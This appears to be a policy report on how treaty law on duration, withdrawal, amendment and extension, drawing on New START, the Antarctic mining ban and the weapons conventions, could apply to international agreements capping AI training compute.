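# Treaty duration, withdrawal and indefinite extension as precedents for AI agreements

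## How treaties begin, last and end

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, whether the parties call it a convention, a protocol, a pact or something else. Its duration clauses set how long the parties' commitments last and on what terms a state can withdraw. If a treaty has no such clause, general international law determines its duration.

Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* examines a random sample of UN-registered agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. The typical agreement in the sample has a finite duration and lets a party withdraw. More than 80 percent of the economic agreements have an end date, compared with just over half of the environmental ones. Koremenos notes that this pattern fits badly with a common view in international relations, that states make promises credible by limiting their own freedom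 to back out. Arms control negotiators have had to decide how long treaties should last and whether parties may leave for a century, and the people now drafting proposals for international limits on artificial intelligence face the same choice.

### From signature to entry into force

Most of the general rules on making and ending treaties come from the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in 1980. It has 119 parties, according to United Nations records. The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it. American officials still accept many of its rules as customary law, which binds states through their general practice.

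A treaty begins when negotiators agree on a text and, usually, sign it. States may agree that signature alone binds them, but they normally sign important treaties subject to ratification. Ratification is a state's formal act of accepting a treaty as binding, usually after its legislature approves. Even before it ratifies, a state that has signed must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, under Article 18 of the Convention, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A government that signed a limit on AI training and then rushed through a very large training run before the limit took effect would arguably break that rule.

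A treaty's obligations start to bind when it enters into force. The treaty normally sets the condition for this, such as a date or a number of ratifications. If it sets none, it enters into force once every negotiating state has consented to be bound. From then on, each party must perform the treaty in good faith and cannot use its domestic law to excuse a failure. States can agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, but unless they agree otherwise, any of them can stop by announcing that it will not become a party.

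Ratification is the difficult step because it moves the treaty from the negotiators to domestic politics. The American rule is unusually demanding. The U.S. Senate's *Advice and Consent* traces it to the Constitutional Convention of 1787, where several delegates objected to an early draft that gave the Senate alone the power to make treaties. The final text gave that power to the president, with the Senate's advice and consent, provided that two thirds of the senators present agree. If all 100 senators are present, 34 can defeat a treaty.

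The Senate can also change a treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties*, the Senate first considers the treaty text, which senators may amend at any point, and then votes on a separate resolution of ratification, which empowers the president to ratify the treaty. Rynearson, a former legislative lawyer for the Senate, explained in an oral history interview that because senators may refuse consent for any reason, they may also attach conditions to it. A president who returns to the Senate a few years later to extend a treaty therefore risks both losing the vote and receiving new conditions that could unsettle the bargain with the other side.

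Presidents can also make executive agreements, which are binding international agreements made without the Senate's two-thirds vote. The National Archives' *Locating Information on Historical Treaties in U.S. Senate Records* distinguishes them from treaties by whether they go to the Senate for advice and consent, as treaties do.

### Extending, changing and leaving

Extension is one of two ways to prolong a treaty that look alike but differ sharply in law. It relies on a clause the treaty already contains. In 2021, the United States and Russia extended New START, their treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, by five years under a clause the US Senate had approved with the rest of the treaty.

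An amendment changes the treaty's text. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, the Vienna Convention subjects an amendment to the same rules of consent as a new treaty, and an amendment to a treaty with many parties does not bind those that decline it. In 2016, for example, the parties to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, adopted the Kigali Amendment to limit a further class of chemicals. The amendment needed separate consent from the US Senate, which gave it in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, five more than the minimum. The Convention's rules are only defaults, so drafters can write an easier amendment procedure into the original treaty.

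A treaty expires when its stated term runs out without being extended, as New START's did in February 2026. Termination is a deliberate act that ends a treaty for all its parties. The parties can agree to end the treaty or replace it with a later one on the same subject, and some treaties allow one state's notice to end them for everyone. Japan gave such notice under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty in 1934, and the treaty ended for all five naval powers two years later. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers this treaty relevant to AI because it put numerical limits on technology that did not yet exist, including the displacement of future warships.

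Withdrawal is narrower than termination because one party leaves and the others remain. The United States left the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2020, and the agreement stayed in force for everyone else. In a treaty between two states, withdrawal by either one ends the treaty, as happened when the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia in 2002. A withdrawal clause usually requires a notice period. Many arms control treaties also contain a supreme interests clause, which requires the departing state to cite extraordinary events that have jeopardized its supreme interests. Unless the treaty allows otherwise, a state must withdraw from the whole treaty rather than from individual articles. Withdrawal frees the state from future obligations but does not undo what the parties have already done under the treaty.

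Suspension halts obligations without ending the treaty. Russia announced in 2023 that it was suspending its part in New START, alleging American violations. The Vienna Convention permits suspension where the treaty provides for it, where all parties consent, or in response to a material breach. A material breach is an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. In a treaty with many parties, the others must normally agree unanimously before they suspend it for everyone. But any party not in breach may suspend its own obligations if the treaty is of a kind where one state's breach radically changes the position of all. Limits on weapons fit that description, since each state holds back only because its rivals do, and a limit on AI development probably would too.

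A review conference is a periodic meeting at which the parties assess how a treaty is working but have no power to end it, so it is different from all of these events.

### The default rules of the Vienna Convention

Under Article 54 of the Convention, a treaty can end, or a party can leave it, either as the treaty's own provisions allow or at any time with the consent of all the parties. Only two governments need to agree if the treaty is between Washington and Moscow. Unanimous consent is close to unattainable when a treaty has nearly 200 members, so in practice a party's ability to leave depends on how the exit clause is drafted.

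Article 56 covers treaties with no exit clause. A state may leave such a treaty only if the parties demonstrably intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. Koremenos describes the article as a presumption against leaving and cites two legal scholars who regard it as customary law, which would extend it to states outside the Convention. Drafters who write nothing about duration therefore get something close to the strictest arrangement available, a permanent treaty with no unilateral exit, and must deliberately choose a finite term if they want one. The United Nations Charter is one treaty without a termination clause. Arms control negotiators have seldom left the point open, and every treaty in Finke's survey of nuclear, biological, naval and environmental agreements has some provision for a state that wants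 to leave. None of them sets out criteria for recognizing that the treaty has achieved its purpose and can end.

Article 62 deals with a fundamental change of circumstances, the argument that the world has changed so much that a treaty should no longer hold. It bars states from using this argument unless they meet a series of tests.

- The parties did not foresee the change.
- The circumstances that changed were an essential basis of the parties' consent.
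- The change radically transforms the obligations that remain to be performed.
- The state making the argument did not cause the change by its own breach.

A state also cannot use this argument against a treaty that fixes a boundary. A state that meets every test must still notify the other parties and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections.

Finke suggests that a party to an AI agreement might meet these tests if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. That could well count as an essential change, but it would have trouble meeting the requirement that nobody foresaw it, because an outsider catching up is among the most obvious dangers for negotiators to discuss. Rapid technical progress would face the same problem, since it would be the reason for the agreement. In 1997, when Hungary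 tried to escape a treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams along the Danube, the International Court of Justice similarly found that advances in environmental knowledge had not been completely unforeseen. A state that wants the freedom to leave an AI agreement when the technology shifts should write that freedom into the text rather than rely on Article 62.

### What an AI agreement would limit

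How long an AI agreement should last becomes a difficult question when the agreement binds states to limit AI development, rather than to do something like share research or open a hotline. The usual proposal is a compute cap, an upper limit on the amount of computation used to train an AI system. The cap is typically expressed in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform, added up over the whole training run.

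*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for international AI agreements. The proposals that give a figure would cap training compute at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold range. The lowest cap comes from a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as an extinction risk. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute as the draft would allow.

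Compute appeals to treaty drafters because it leaves physical traces. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips that very few companies can make. But compute is only a proxy for capability, which is what governments care about. Finke points out that AI would keep improving under a cap as developers found better algorithms and data. The same cap would then permit stronger systems each year. Koopmanschap and Barten add that enforcement gets harder as dangerous training needs fewer chips, because more actors can break the agreement and inspectors have to find smaller sites. They put the limit of reliable satellite detection at facilities drawing about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

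Conversely, the parties might want to raise the cap if safety research succeeded. Finke uses the term "relaxation condition" for a condition that loosens or ends the limits once it is met. An AI agreement would therefore need two kinds of flexibility, in its duration and in its cap, and a treaty could be permanent while its cap remained adjustable.

No such agreement exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places international compute proposals at the conceptual or early negotiation stage, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their draft is missing. Diplomacy picked up in the autumn of 2026. In September, China and the United States agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, with no mention of limits on development (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The same month, Singapore proposed a United Nations framework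 convention on AI safety, although its foreign minister thought it too late to ask for a pause (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Days earlier, President Trump had rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

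### The question and the four designs

Governments unsure about AI may accept a temporary limit more readily than a permanent one, but the danger that justifies the limit may outlast any term they would agree to. Arms control treaties and proposals modeled on them offer four designs that could let an AI agreement start as temporary and become permanent without a second ratification fight.

- Under unlimited duration from the first day, the treaty has no end date, although individual parties may still be able to leave; the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft takes this form.
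- Under a fixed term that lapses unless renewed, the treaty ends on a stated date if the parties do nothing, as New START did.
- Under a first term followed by a majority vote on permanence, the parties accept a set number of years and agree in advance that a later conference will decide how long the treaty continues, as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons.
- Under a default-to-continue clause, the treaty or limit stays in force unless a party or a required majority acts to end it, as the Washington Naval Treaty would have done after 1936 if no government had given notice.

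## Unlimited duration from the first day

A treaty of unlimited duration needs legislative approval only once. In the United States, its supporters would have to win two thirds of the Senate, probably while the concern that produced the treaty was still fresh. They would not have to win that vote again a few years later, after attention had moved elsewhere.

An end date would also affect how companies and governments behave while the treaty is in force. If a compute cap were due to lapse in 2032, a developer could spend 2031 buying chips, building data centers and preparing a training run for the day after expiry. Its competitors would have good reason to do the same. Opponents of the limits would also have a date to organize around. They would win if renewal failed, which delay alone might achieve, whereas a permanent treaty would require them to persuade a government to withdraw. They could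 still lobby for a higher cap under a permanent treaty.

Scher and colleagues also favor unlimited duration because nobody knows how long the world will need the limits. They want to halt progress toward superintelligence until researchers solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably pursue the goals people intend. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt it would be enough and want room for a halt of decades. Leaders can agree to end a permanent treaty early if it proves longer than necessary, whereas they would have to negotiate again if a five-year treaty proved too short. This argument depends on the parties being able to agree to stop. A country that was behind in AI might prefer to keep the freeze, and the draft's voting rules would let either the United States or China keep it in place.

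### Leaving under Article XV

The draft gives the agreement unlimited duration in the first line of Article XV, and the rest of the article deals with withdrawal. Two bodies matter here. The Coalition Technical Body would track chips and coordinate inspections, and an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would oversee it. A state that wanted to leave would go through these steps:

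1. It decides that extraordinary events related to the agreement's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests.
2. It notifies the Coalition Technical Body 12 months in advance.
3. During those 12 months, it helps the other parties certify that it will be unable to build or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must move all its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment out of its territory, to a place the Executive Council approves, or permanently disable them.
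4. After leaving, it remains exposed to "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that it is trying to develop superintelligence. These include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware.

A cluster counts as large if it has more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The *Summary*, a shorter account that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in May 2026, compares that capacity to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. A departing country would therefore lose almost all of its serious AI hardware, down to clusters about the size of that lab's.

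This reverses the usual effect of a withdrawal clause. A state that left would be worse off than one that stayed, because members could keep running existing AI models in monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues say these measures go beyond anything they readily found in the history of withdrawal clauses. They justify the measures by the danger that one departure would set off a race.

Enforcement is the weak point, because the third step relies on the cooperation of a government that has just decided its supreme interests lie outside the agreement, and nobody could easily disarm the United States or China against its will. For parties worried about this, the draft's commentary suggests stronger measures that the draft itself does not include. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's clusters, chips could require periodic approval from several countries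 to keep working, or key data centers could be put in third countries that could confiscate them.

### Changing the limits without ending the treaty

The draft fixes the ban on developing superintelligence, the institutions and the duty to accept monitoring, but it provides several ways to change the technical limits. Those limits include a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on training, a cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models, the maximum size of an unmonitored chip cluster, and the boundaries of forbidden research.

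The Coalition Technical Body can ordinarily change these limits, but either member of the Executive Council can veto its changes. If inaction would pose a security risk, the body's Director-General can change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

Suppose tests showed dangerous abilities in a model trained with half the permitted computation. The Director-General could lower the cap that day, but it would go back to 10²⁴ FLOP unless the United States and China both accepted the new figure within a month.

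Article XIV governs changes to the articles themselves. The Executive Council proposes an amendment, circulates it to all parties with an explanation, and adopts it by consensus. Other parties can recommend amendments, but the Council does not have to act on them. Every three years, starting three years after entry into force, the Council must also invite all parties to a conference, which reviews whether the agreement is meeting its purposes but cannot change its limits.

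The consensus rule would protect the agreement against short-term pressure to weaken it, which is how Scher and colleagues see it, but it would also make the agreement hard to strengthen as algorithms improve. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a training run at the cap would achieve what takes 243 times as much computation at the start, or about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The draft restricts research on algorithms to slow this trend. To the extent that the restrictions failed, a government that wanted looser limits could get them by vetoing every proposal to tighten the cap.

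The amendment rule also departs from the Vienna Convention's default, since two governments could rewrite the obligations of every other member. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave other countries more say. Its Article XV is almost identical, but its council had 15 members, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. A majority of that council could approve technical changes, while amendments needed the acceptance of every party. If the council recommended an amendment, any party that did not reject it within 90 days counted as accepting it. The November 2025 draft gives other countries less say in exchange for speed and the support of the two countries whose participation matters most.

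Under Article XIV, amendments take effect once the Council agrees, without a second ratification by national legislatures. Senators voting for the original agreement would therefore be accepting future amendments they had not seen. They might refuse, or attach a condition requiring the president to bring amendments back to them.

### The weapons treaties behind the draft

Article XV takes its language from existing bans on whole classes of weapons, most closely the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article XVI of that convention, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article XVI Duration and Withdrawal*, has the same statement of unlimited duration and nearly the same wording on extraordinary events and supreme interests.

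Under the chemical convention, a departing state must give 90 days' notice to all the other parties, the convention's executive council, the treaty's depositary and the UN Security Council, and the notice must include a statement of the events that the state believes justify leaving. The AI draft requires notice only to the Coalition Technical Body and does not ask for a statement of reasons. This omission looks like an oversight, and drafters could add the requirement in one sentence. An honest government could explain its reasons publicly with little difficulty, and the other parties could respond during the notice period.

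The chemical convention also provides that a state that withdraws keeps its duties under other international law, particularly the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. AI has no equivalent of the Geneva Protocol, which helps explain why the draft relies on physical disarmament and the threat of force.

The Biological Weapons Convention combines unlimited duration with a similar right to leave and a review conference every five years, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Its parties rarely amend it. Scher and colleagues note that the parties have instead used the review conferences to add voluntary confidence-building measures. Scher and colleagues chose a three-year interval for their own draft because AI changes quickly, and they think even that may be too long. More frequent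 meetings would help only if they led to decisions, and voluntary measures would be a poor substitute for lowering a cap that had become unsafe.

The United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) has the strictest exit terms of the three. Withdrawal requires a statement of reasons and takes effect 12 months after notice. If the departing state is party to an armed conflict when the 12 months end, it remains bound until it is no longer party to one. This prevents withdrawal when a government would most want the weapon. The AI draft has no such rule, although a war would also give a government its strongest motive to seek a military advantage through AI.

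The nuclear prohibition treaty is weaker evidence that states will accept permanence, because no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Those states object to giving up their weapons at all, so their absence doesn't show that the treaty's duration put them off. But the countries bound by its permanent terms are those with the least to give up. Under an AI agreement, the United States and China would have the most to give up.

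### The Antarctic mining ban

The environmental protocol to the Antarctic Treaty shows how negotiators can make a ban open-ended while giving doubtful governments some assurance about the future. The parties adopted it in Madrid in 1991, after Australia and France had turned against an earlier convention that would have regulated mining. Article 7 prohibits all activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research. The ban has no end date, but the procedure for altering it changes after 50 years. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* calls the idea that it is a 50-year ban a common misconception.

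The protocol entered into force on 14 January 1998. Until 2048, lifting the ban requires the unanimous agreement of the Consultative Parties, the countries with votes on Antarctic affairs. After that, any one of them can call a review conference. The text of the relevant article, available in the Biodiversity Center of Japan's *Article 25 Modification or Amendment*, sets these conditions for a change:

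- A majority of the parties must adopt it, including three quarters of the states that were Consultative Parties in 1991.
- Three quarters of the current Consultative Parties must then ratify it, including every one of the 1991 group.
- A change to the mining ban must include a binding legal regime for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what terms.

There were 26 Consultative Parties in 1991. At least 20 of them would have to vote for a change, and all 26 would have to ratify it, so each keeps a veto even after 2048. But if an adopted change has not entered into force within three years, any party can give notice and leave two years later. If a conference adopted a change in 2048, the earliest such exit would be in 2053.

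The United States delayed the protocol over these rules. After the April 1991 negotiating session, its chief delegate, Curtis Bohlen, told reporters that the ban would last at least 50 years but was "not a permanent ban" (The Christian Science Monitor, *Antarctic Mining Ban Gains Ground*, 1991). In June the Americans blocked the planned signing, although the other 25 voting members were ready to go ahead (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Blocks Treaty to Protect Antarctica*). A British minister told Parliament that Washington wanted more time to consider how the parties could amend a minerals ban (Hansard, 1991). On 3 July, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would sign. He said the revised terms for lifting the ban protected Antarctica "without foreclosing the options of future generations" (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991).

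So a government with doubts about permanence accepted a ban with no end date once it was satisfied with the procedure for changing it. The other parties gave up little by agreeing to that procedure, because the ban stays in place if they do nothing. The requirement for a legal regime on mining is also close to a condition for relaxing the ban, though it concerns how states would govern mining, not whether mining has become safe. An AI agreement could similarly keep its cap until a binding system for supervising larger training runs was in force.

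The precedent has limits, however. No country was mining in Antarctica in 1991, so the ban closed no existing industry. Fifty years is also a very long time in AI, so a review date would have to come much sooner to reassure governments about future benefits. The sooner it came, the more it would resemble an expiry date for companies to prepare for.

### Whether governments would sign

A government that is unsure about AI may refuse to give up its benefits permanently. It could expect larger models to bring new medicines, faster growth or military advantage, and it cannot know today how much of that a cap would prevent. An American president or a Chinese leader would also have to persuade politicians and businesses at home to accept the agreement before it had any international backing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan forgoes beneficial capabilities, imposes costs on industry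 and gives up the American lead.

Part of their answer is that the agreement leaves much of AI available. People could keep using existing models, and according to MIRI, the research restrictions would explicitly permit narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation.

One of the draft's authors also answered the objection in an online discussion with a reader. The author imagines the agreement being created only once at least some world leaders are already very worried about superintelligence. Countries would then choose between joining, with access to chips for running existing models, and staying outside, with no chips or the risk that members would disrupt their AI projects, so refusing to sign would be unattractive. The author conceded that the team had no particular expertise in withdrawal terms and little confidence in the ones it had chosen,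 and expected governments to negotiate them heavily. Those who drafted the earlier version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* likewise wrote that they were not well versed in international law.

The reply is persuasive for a country deciding whether to join a coalition that already includes the United States and China, but it does much less to explain why those two would join first. Neither would face a coalition able to cut off its chips, so only fear of superintelligence, or of the other country reaching it, could make a permanent limit attractive. The exit terms make their decision harder. A government might accept a permanent treaty if it could leave when its assessment changed, but under these terms it would have to surrender its AI infrastructure to leave.

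Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once. They sketch a hypothetical path that begins with a joint declaration by the two countries on responsible AI and voluntary tracking of chips. Next come secure communication channels, confidential disclosures about powerful systems and advance notice of large training runs. Only then would the two countries negotiate limits, test ways to verify them and write them into a formal agreement. The channel for AI incidents that China and the United States agreed on in September 2026 resembles one of the early steps.

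On this path, an AI agreement starts with tentative measures rather than a temporary treaty. These are mostly political commitments, which either government could abandon without going through a withdrawal procedure. Giving the later treaty unlimited duration avoids a second ratification fight, but this path delays the first, and no binding cap on training applies until the treaty is ratified.

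## A fixed term that lapses unless renewed

A government can accept an agreement with an end date without deciding how dangerous AI will be in twenty years. A government that fears superintelligence and one that thinks the danger is exaggerated could both sign a five-year compute cap, each expecting to be proved right before it ends. The skeptical government risks at most five years of lost benefits. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, by contrast, it could not withdraw without giving up its large chip clusters.

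An end date such as 1 January 2032 is also easy to verify, whereas the parties could argue for years about whether alignment research had succeeded. Because the agreement ends if nobody acts, governments that want to keep the limits have to make their case again, using any evidence that has emerged since. That matters for a compute cap, since a number chosen today will probably be wrong in five years.

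### Finke's four criteria

Finke compares a fixed term with six other ways of deciding when to relax an AI agreement. The paper assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed a compute cap, that some countries outside the agreement could still develop advanced AI, and that no member can physically stop another from breaking the cap. Members would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke judges each relaxation condition on four criteria:

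- **Accuracy** is how well the condition tracks whether the parties have dealt with the risks. It has to hold up against companies that try to satisfy the condition without making AI safer, and against anyone who wants to keep the limits after AI has become safe.
- **Verifiability** is how easily the parties can agree, on evidence they all trust, that the time to relax the limits has come.
- **Preservation of sovereignty** is how far a state keeps a plausible way out if its view of AI changes.
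- **Precedent** is how well similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. In ranking them this way, Finke assumes that governments willing to negotiate such an agreement would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and would also expect large economic gains from unrestricted AI. Relaxing the cap too early or too late would then be a very serious mistake. Sovereignty matters because a state that feels trapped is more likely to cheat.

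The grades are Finke's own qualitative judgments:

| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal over extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| A period without AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
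| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Leaving the conditions to a later decision | N/A | High | N/A | Medium |

They are rough. Finke's text, for example, rates the precedent for having no relaxation condition as low, while the table gives it a medium.

A fixed term does best on verifiability and precedent, the two criteria Finke considers least important. It does worst on accuracy, which Finke considers most important, because the term ends on a set date whether or not the danger has passed.

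Progress in preparedness comes closest to measuring what governments care about, because it covers both safety research and society's readiness for shocks such as cyberattacks and job losses, but nobody yet knows how to write it into a treaty. One possible condition would require an AI system to withstand determined attempts to make it produce harmful answers. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours on such attempts, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the challenge opened to the public, several people did so within five days. If governments had accepted the first result as proof of safety, they would have relaxed the treaty's cap too soon.

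The remaining conditions are open to manipulation or obstruction. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause AI incidents, and a period with few incidents under a cap is weak evidence of what would happen without one. A global project would replace competing companies with a single international effort, but if the agreement required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the cap in place by staying out.

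### Five years, then a decision

Finke recommends a five-year agreement in which the cap applies from the start and the parties decide later on the conditions for relaxing it. During the five years, they would set up an organization to propose these conditions, which would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties accepted the conditions, the agreement would enter a second phase, in which the cap would rise as the conditions were met. If they could not agree on conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could also leave over extraordinary events with four months' notice.

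The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed its parties to research but not to binding cuts in emissions. The cuts came two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. Finke thinks AI moves too fast for governments to wait, so the proposal sets the limits first and leaves only the conditions for ending them until later. Five years under a cap would also show how safety research fares under one.

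This could turn a temporary agreement into a lasting one, but it depends on governments settling a very hard question within five years. Both ways of continuing require their consent. If the United States or China rejected the proposed conditions and also refused a two-year extension, the cap would end. Finke suggests that, if unanimity looked unlikely, a chosen group of signatories could decide instead. That would stop a smaller country from blocking the next phase, but the group's decision would matter only if it included both the United States and China. The proposal also leaves open whether the parties could repeat the two-year extension.

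Timing adds to the risk, because the United States elects a president every four years and at least one election would come before the decision on renewing a five-year agreement.

### Preparing for the expiry date

Finke shares the worry that developers would use the last years of a temporary cap to prepare for its end. The parties might then have to restrict those preparations too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce.

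New START's negotiators faced a similar problem. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers each. It also limited each side to 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not, which kept either from holding a large reserve for a sudden buildup. The equivalent in an AI agreement would be a limit on how many advanced chips a country holds, in addition to the cap on any single training run.

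Even so, Washington made some preparations for the end of New START. To comply with the treaty, the US Navy had converted four launch tubes on each of its ballistic missile submarines so that they could not fire nuclear missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) reports that a law of July 2025 provided $62 million for conversion work on the tubes after 1 March 2026, less than four weeks after the treaty was due to expire. The sum is small for a nuclear program, and the Federation notes that both countries had planned their forces' modernization assuming that neither would exceed the treaty's limits.

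Nuclear forces also take time to expand. The Federation estimates that the United States could load weapons onto bombers within days or weeks, but that adding warheads to its submarines would take many months and refilling 50 empty missile silos would take several years. A company running existing models on a large cluster of chips could switch the cluster to a big training run much faster. Preparation for expiry is therefore a more serious problem for an AI agreement than it was for New START.

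### New START's term and its one extension

New START replaced the 1991 START treaty, which had a 15-year term and allowed successive five-year extensions. The United States and Russia let the earlier treaty lapse in December 2009 while they were still negotiating its successor. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, about 30 percent below the previous ceiling.

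The Senate took eight months to give its advice and consent. As Liang and Kimball recount in *New START on the Brink* (2026), a group of senators led by Jon Kyl demanded a long-term plan and budget for modernizing the nuclear arsenal. The administration responded by planning to spend about $85 billion over ten years on the complex that builds and maintains American warheads. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, six more than the minimum, though Kyl still voted against it. The treaty entered into force on 5 February 2011, and both countries met its limits by the 2018 deadline.

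Article XIV of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* gave New START a term of ten years unless a later agreement replaced it sooner. If either party raised the question of extension, both had to consider it jointly, and they could extend the treaty for "no more than five years." The same article let either party withdraw on three months' notice if it decided that its supreme interests were in jeopardy.

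The first expiry date made governments reconsider the treaty, but much of the argument in 2020 was about issues it did not cover. President Trump wanted an agreement that covered every type of Russian nuclear weapon and included China. Vladimir Putin had already offered a five-year extension without conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Status of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Talks* (2020) describes how the American position shifted as the date approached. Marshall Billingslea, the US negotiator, first suggested that Washington would not extend the treaty unless China joined the talks. China refused because its arsenal was far smaller. By August, Billingslea was instead asking for a politically binding framework for a new treaty, with limits on all warheads and stricter verification. He warned that Washington could demand more for an extension after the US election.

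In October, the United States proposed a short extension combined with a short freeze on both countries' arsenals. Billingslea announced an agreement in principle, which Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, denied. Putin offered an unconditional extension of at least a year, which the White House rejected. Russia then accepted a one-year freeze with no other conditions, but the United States insisted on verifying the freeze, and the talks stalled.

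The treaty survived because Joe Biden won the U.S. election. He took office on 20 January 2021, 16 days before the treaty was due to expire, and wanted to extend it for the full five years. The two governments exchanged diplomatic notes on 26 January, and the extension took effect on 3 February, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2021). The extension required approval from Russia's parliament but not another U.S. Senate vote.

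American officials disagreed about whether five years was too long. Reif and Bugos (2021), in *U.S., Russia Extend New START for Five Years*, quote Secretary of State Antony Blinken's promise to use the time to pursue limits on all of Russia's nuclear weapons. Billingslea complained that the extension gave away American leverage, and Senator Jim Risch predicted that Putin would have no incentive to negotiate. No new treaty followed, as Risch expected, although Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 explains this at least as well. A shorter extension would have been risky too, because a one-year extension would have ended on 5 February 2022, less than three weeks before the invasion.

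### Suspension and expiry

Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023. Russia stopped exchanging data and refused to resume inspections, which had been on hold since the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. It demanded that the United States end its support for Ukraine and that Britain and France join future arms control talks. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data in response. Russia said it would still keep to the treaty's numerical limits. The State Department later found no large-scale activity above them, though it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024.

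By then the two governments could not extend the treaty again under Article XIV, because their 2021 agreement had used all five years that the article allowed. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) described the extension as a one-time option, and the Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* (2026) concludes that the treaty allowed no extension beyond 5 February 2026. The governments could have amended the treaty to allow more time, but Article XV required any amendment to go through the same procedure as the treaty itself, which in the United States meant another two-thirds vote in the Senate.

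Putin proposed a way around this in September 2025. Russia would observe the central limits for one more year if the United States did the same and took no steps that upset the nuclear balance. The offer did not depend on a formal agreement (Liang 2025, *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*), and it included no inspections. Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea, but his administration never formally accepted.

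American experts who supported the offer argued that it would give Washington time to respond to China's nuclear buildup without also facing new Russian deployments. Opponents wanted the United States to be free to add warheads, and some worried that one renewal would create an expectation of more. A temporary AI limit could meet the same resistance, since people who accepted it only because it would end might oppose even a short extension.

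New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the American and Russian strategic arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century (Guterres, *Statement by the Secretary-General on the occasion of the expiration*, 2026). Trump called for "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of an extension. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), Russia's foreign minister said in February that Russia would hold its forces steady if the United States did too, but an American official said he knew of no agreement to do so. In November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that negotiations on new limits have still not begun.

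### The clause or the relationship

New START's duration clause worked well in 2021, when the United States and Russia both wanted to keep the treaty and extended it within two weeks of a change of US president. Its obvious flaw was that it allowed only five extra years, so the two governments had no comparable option in 2026.

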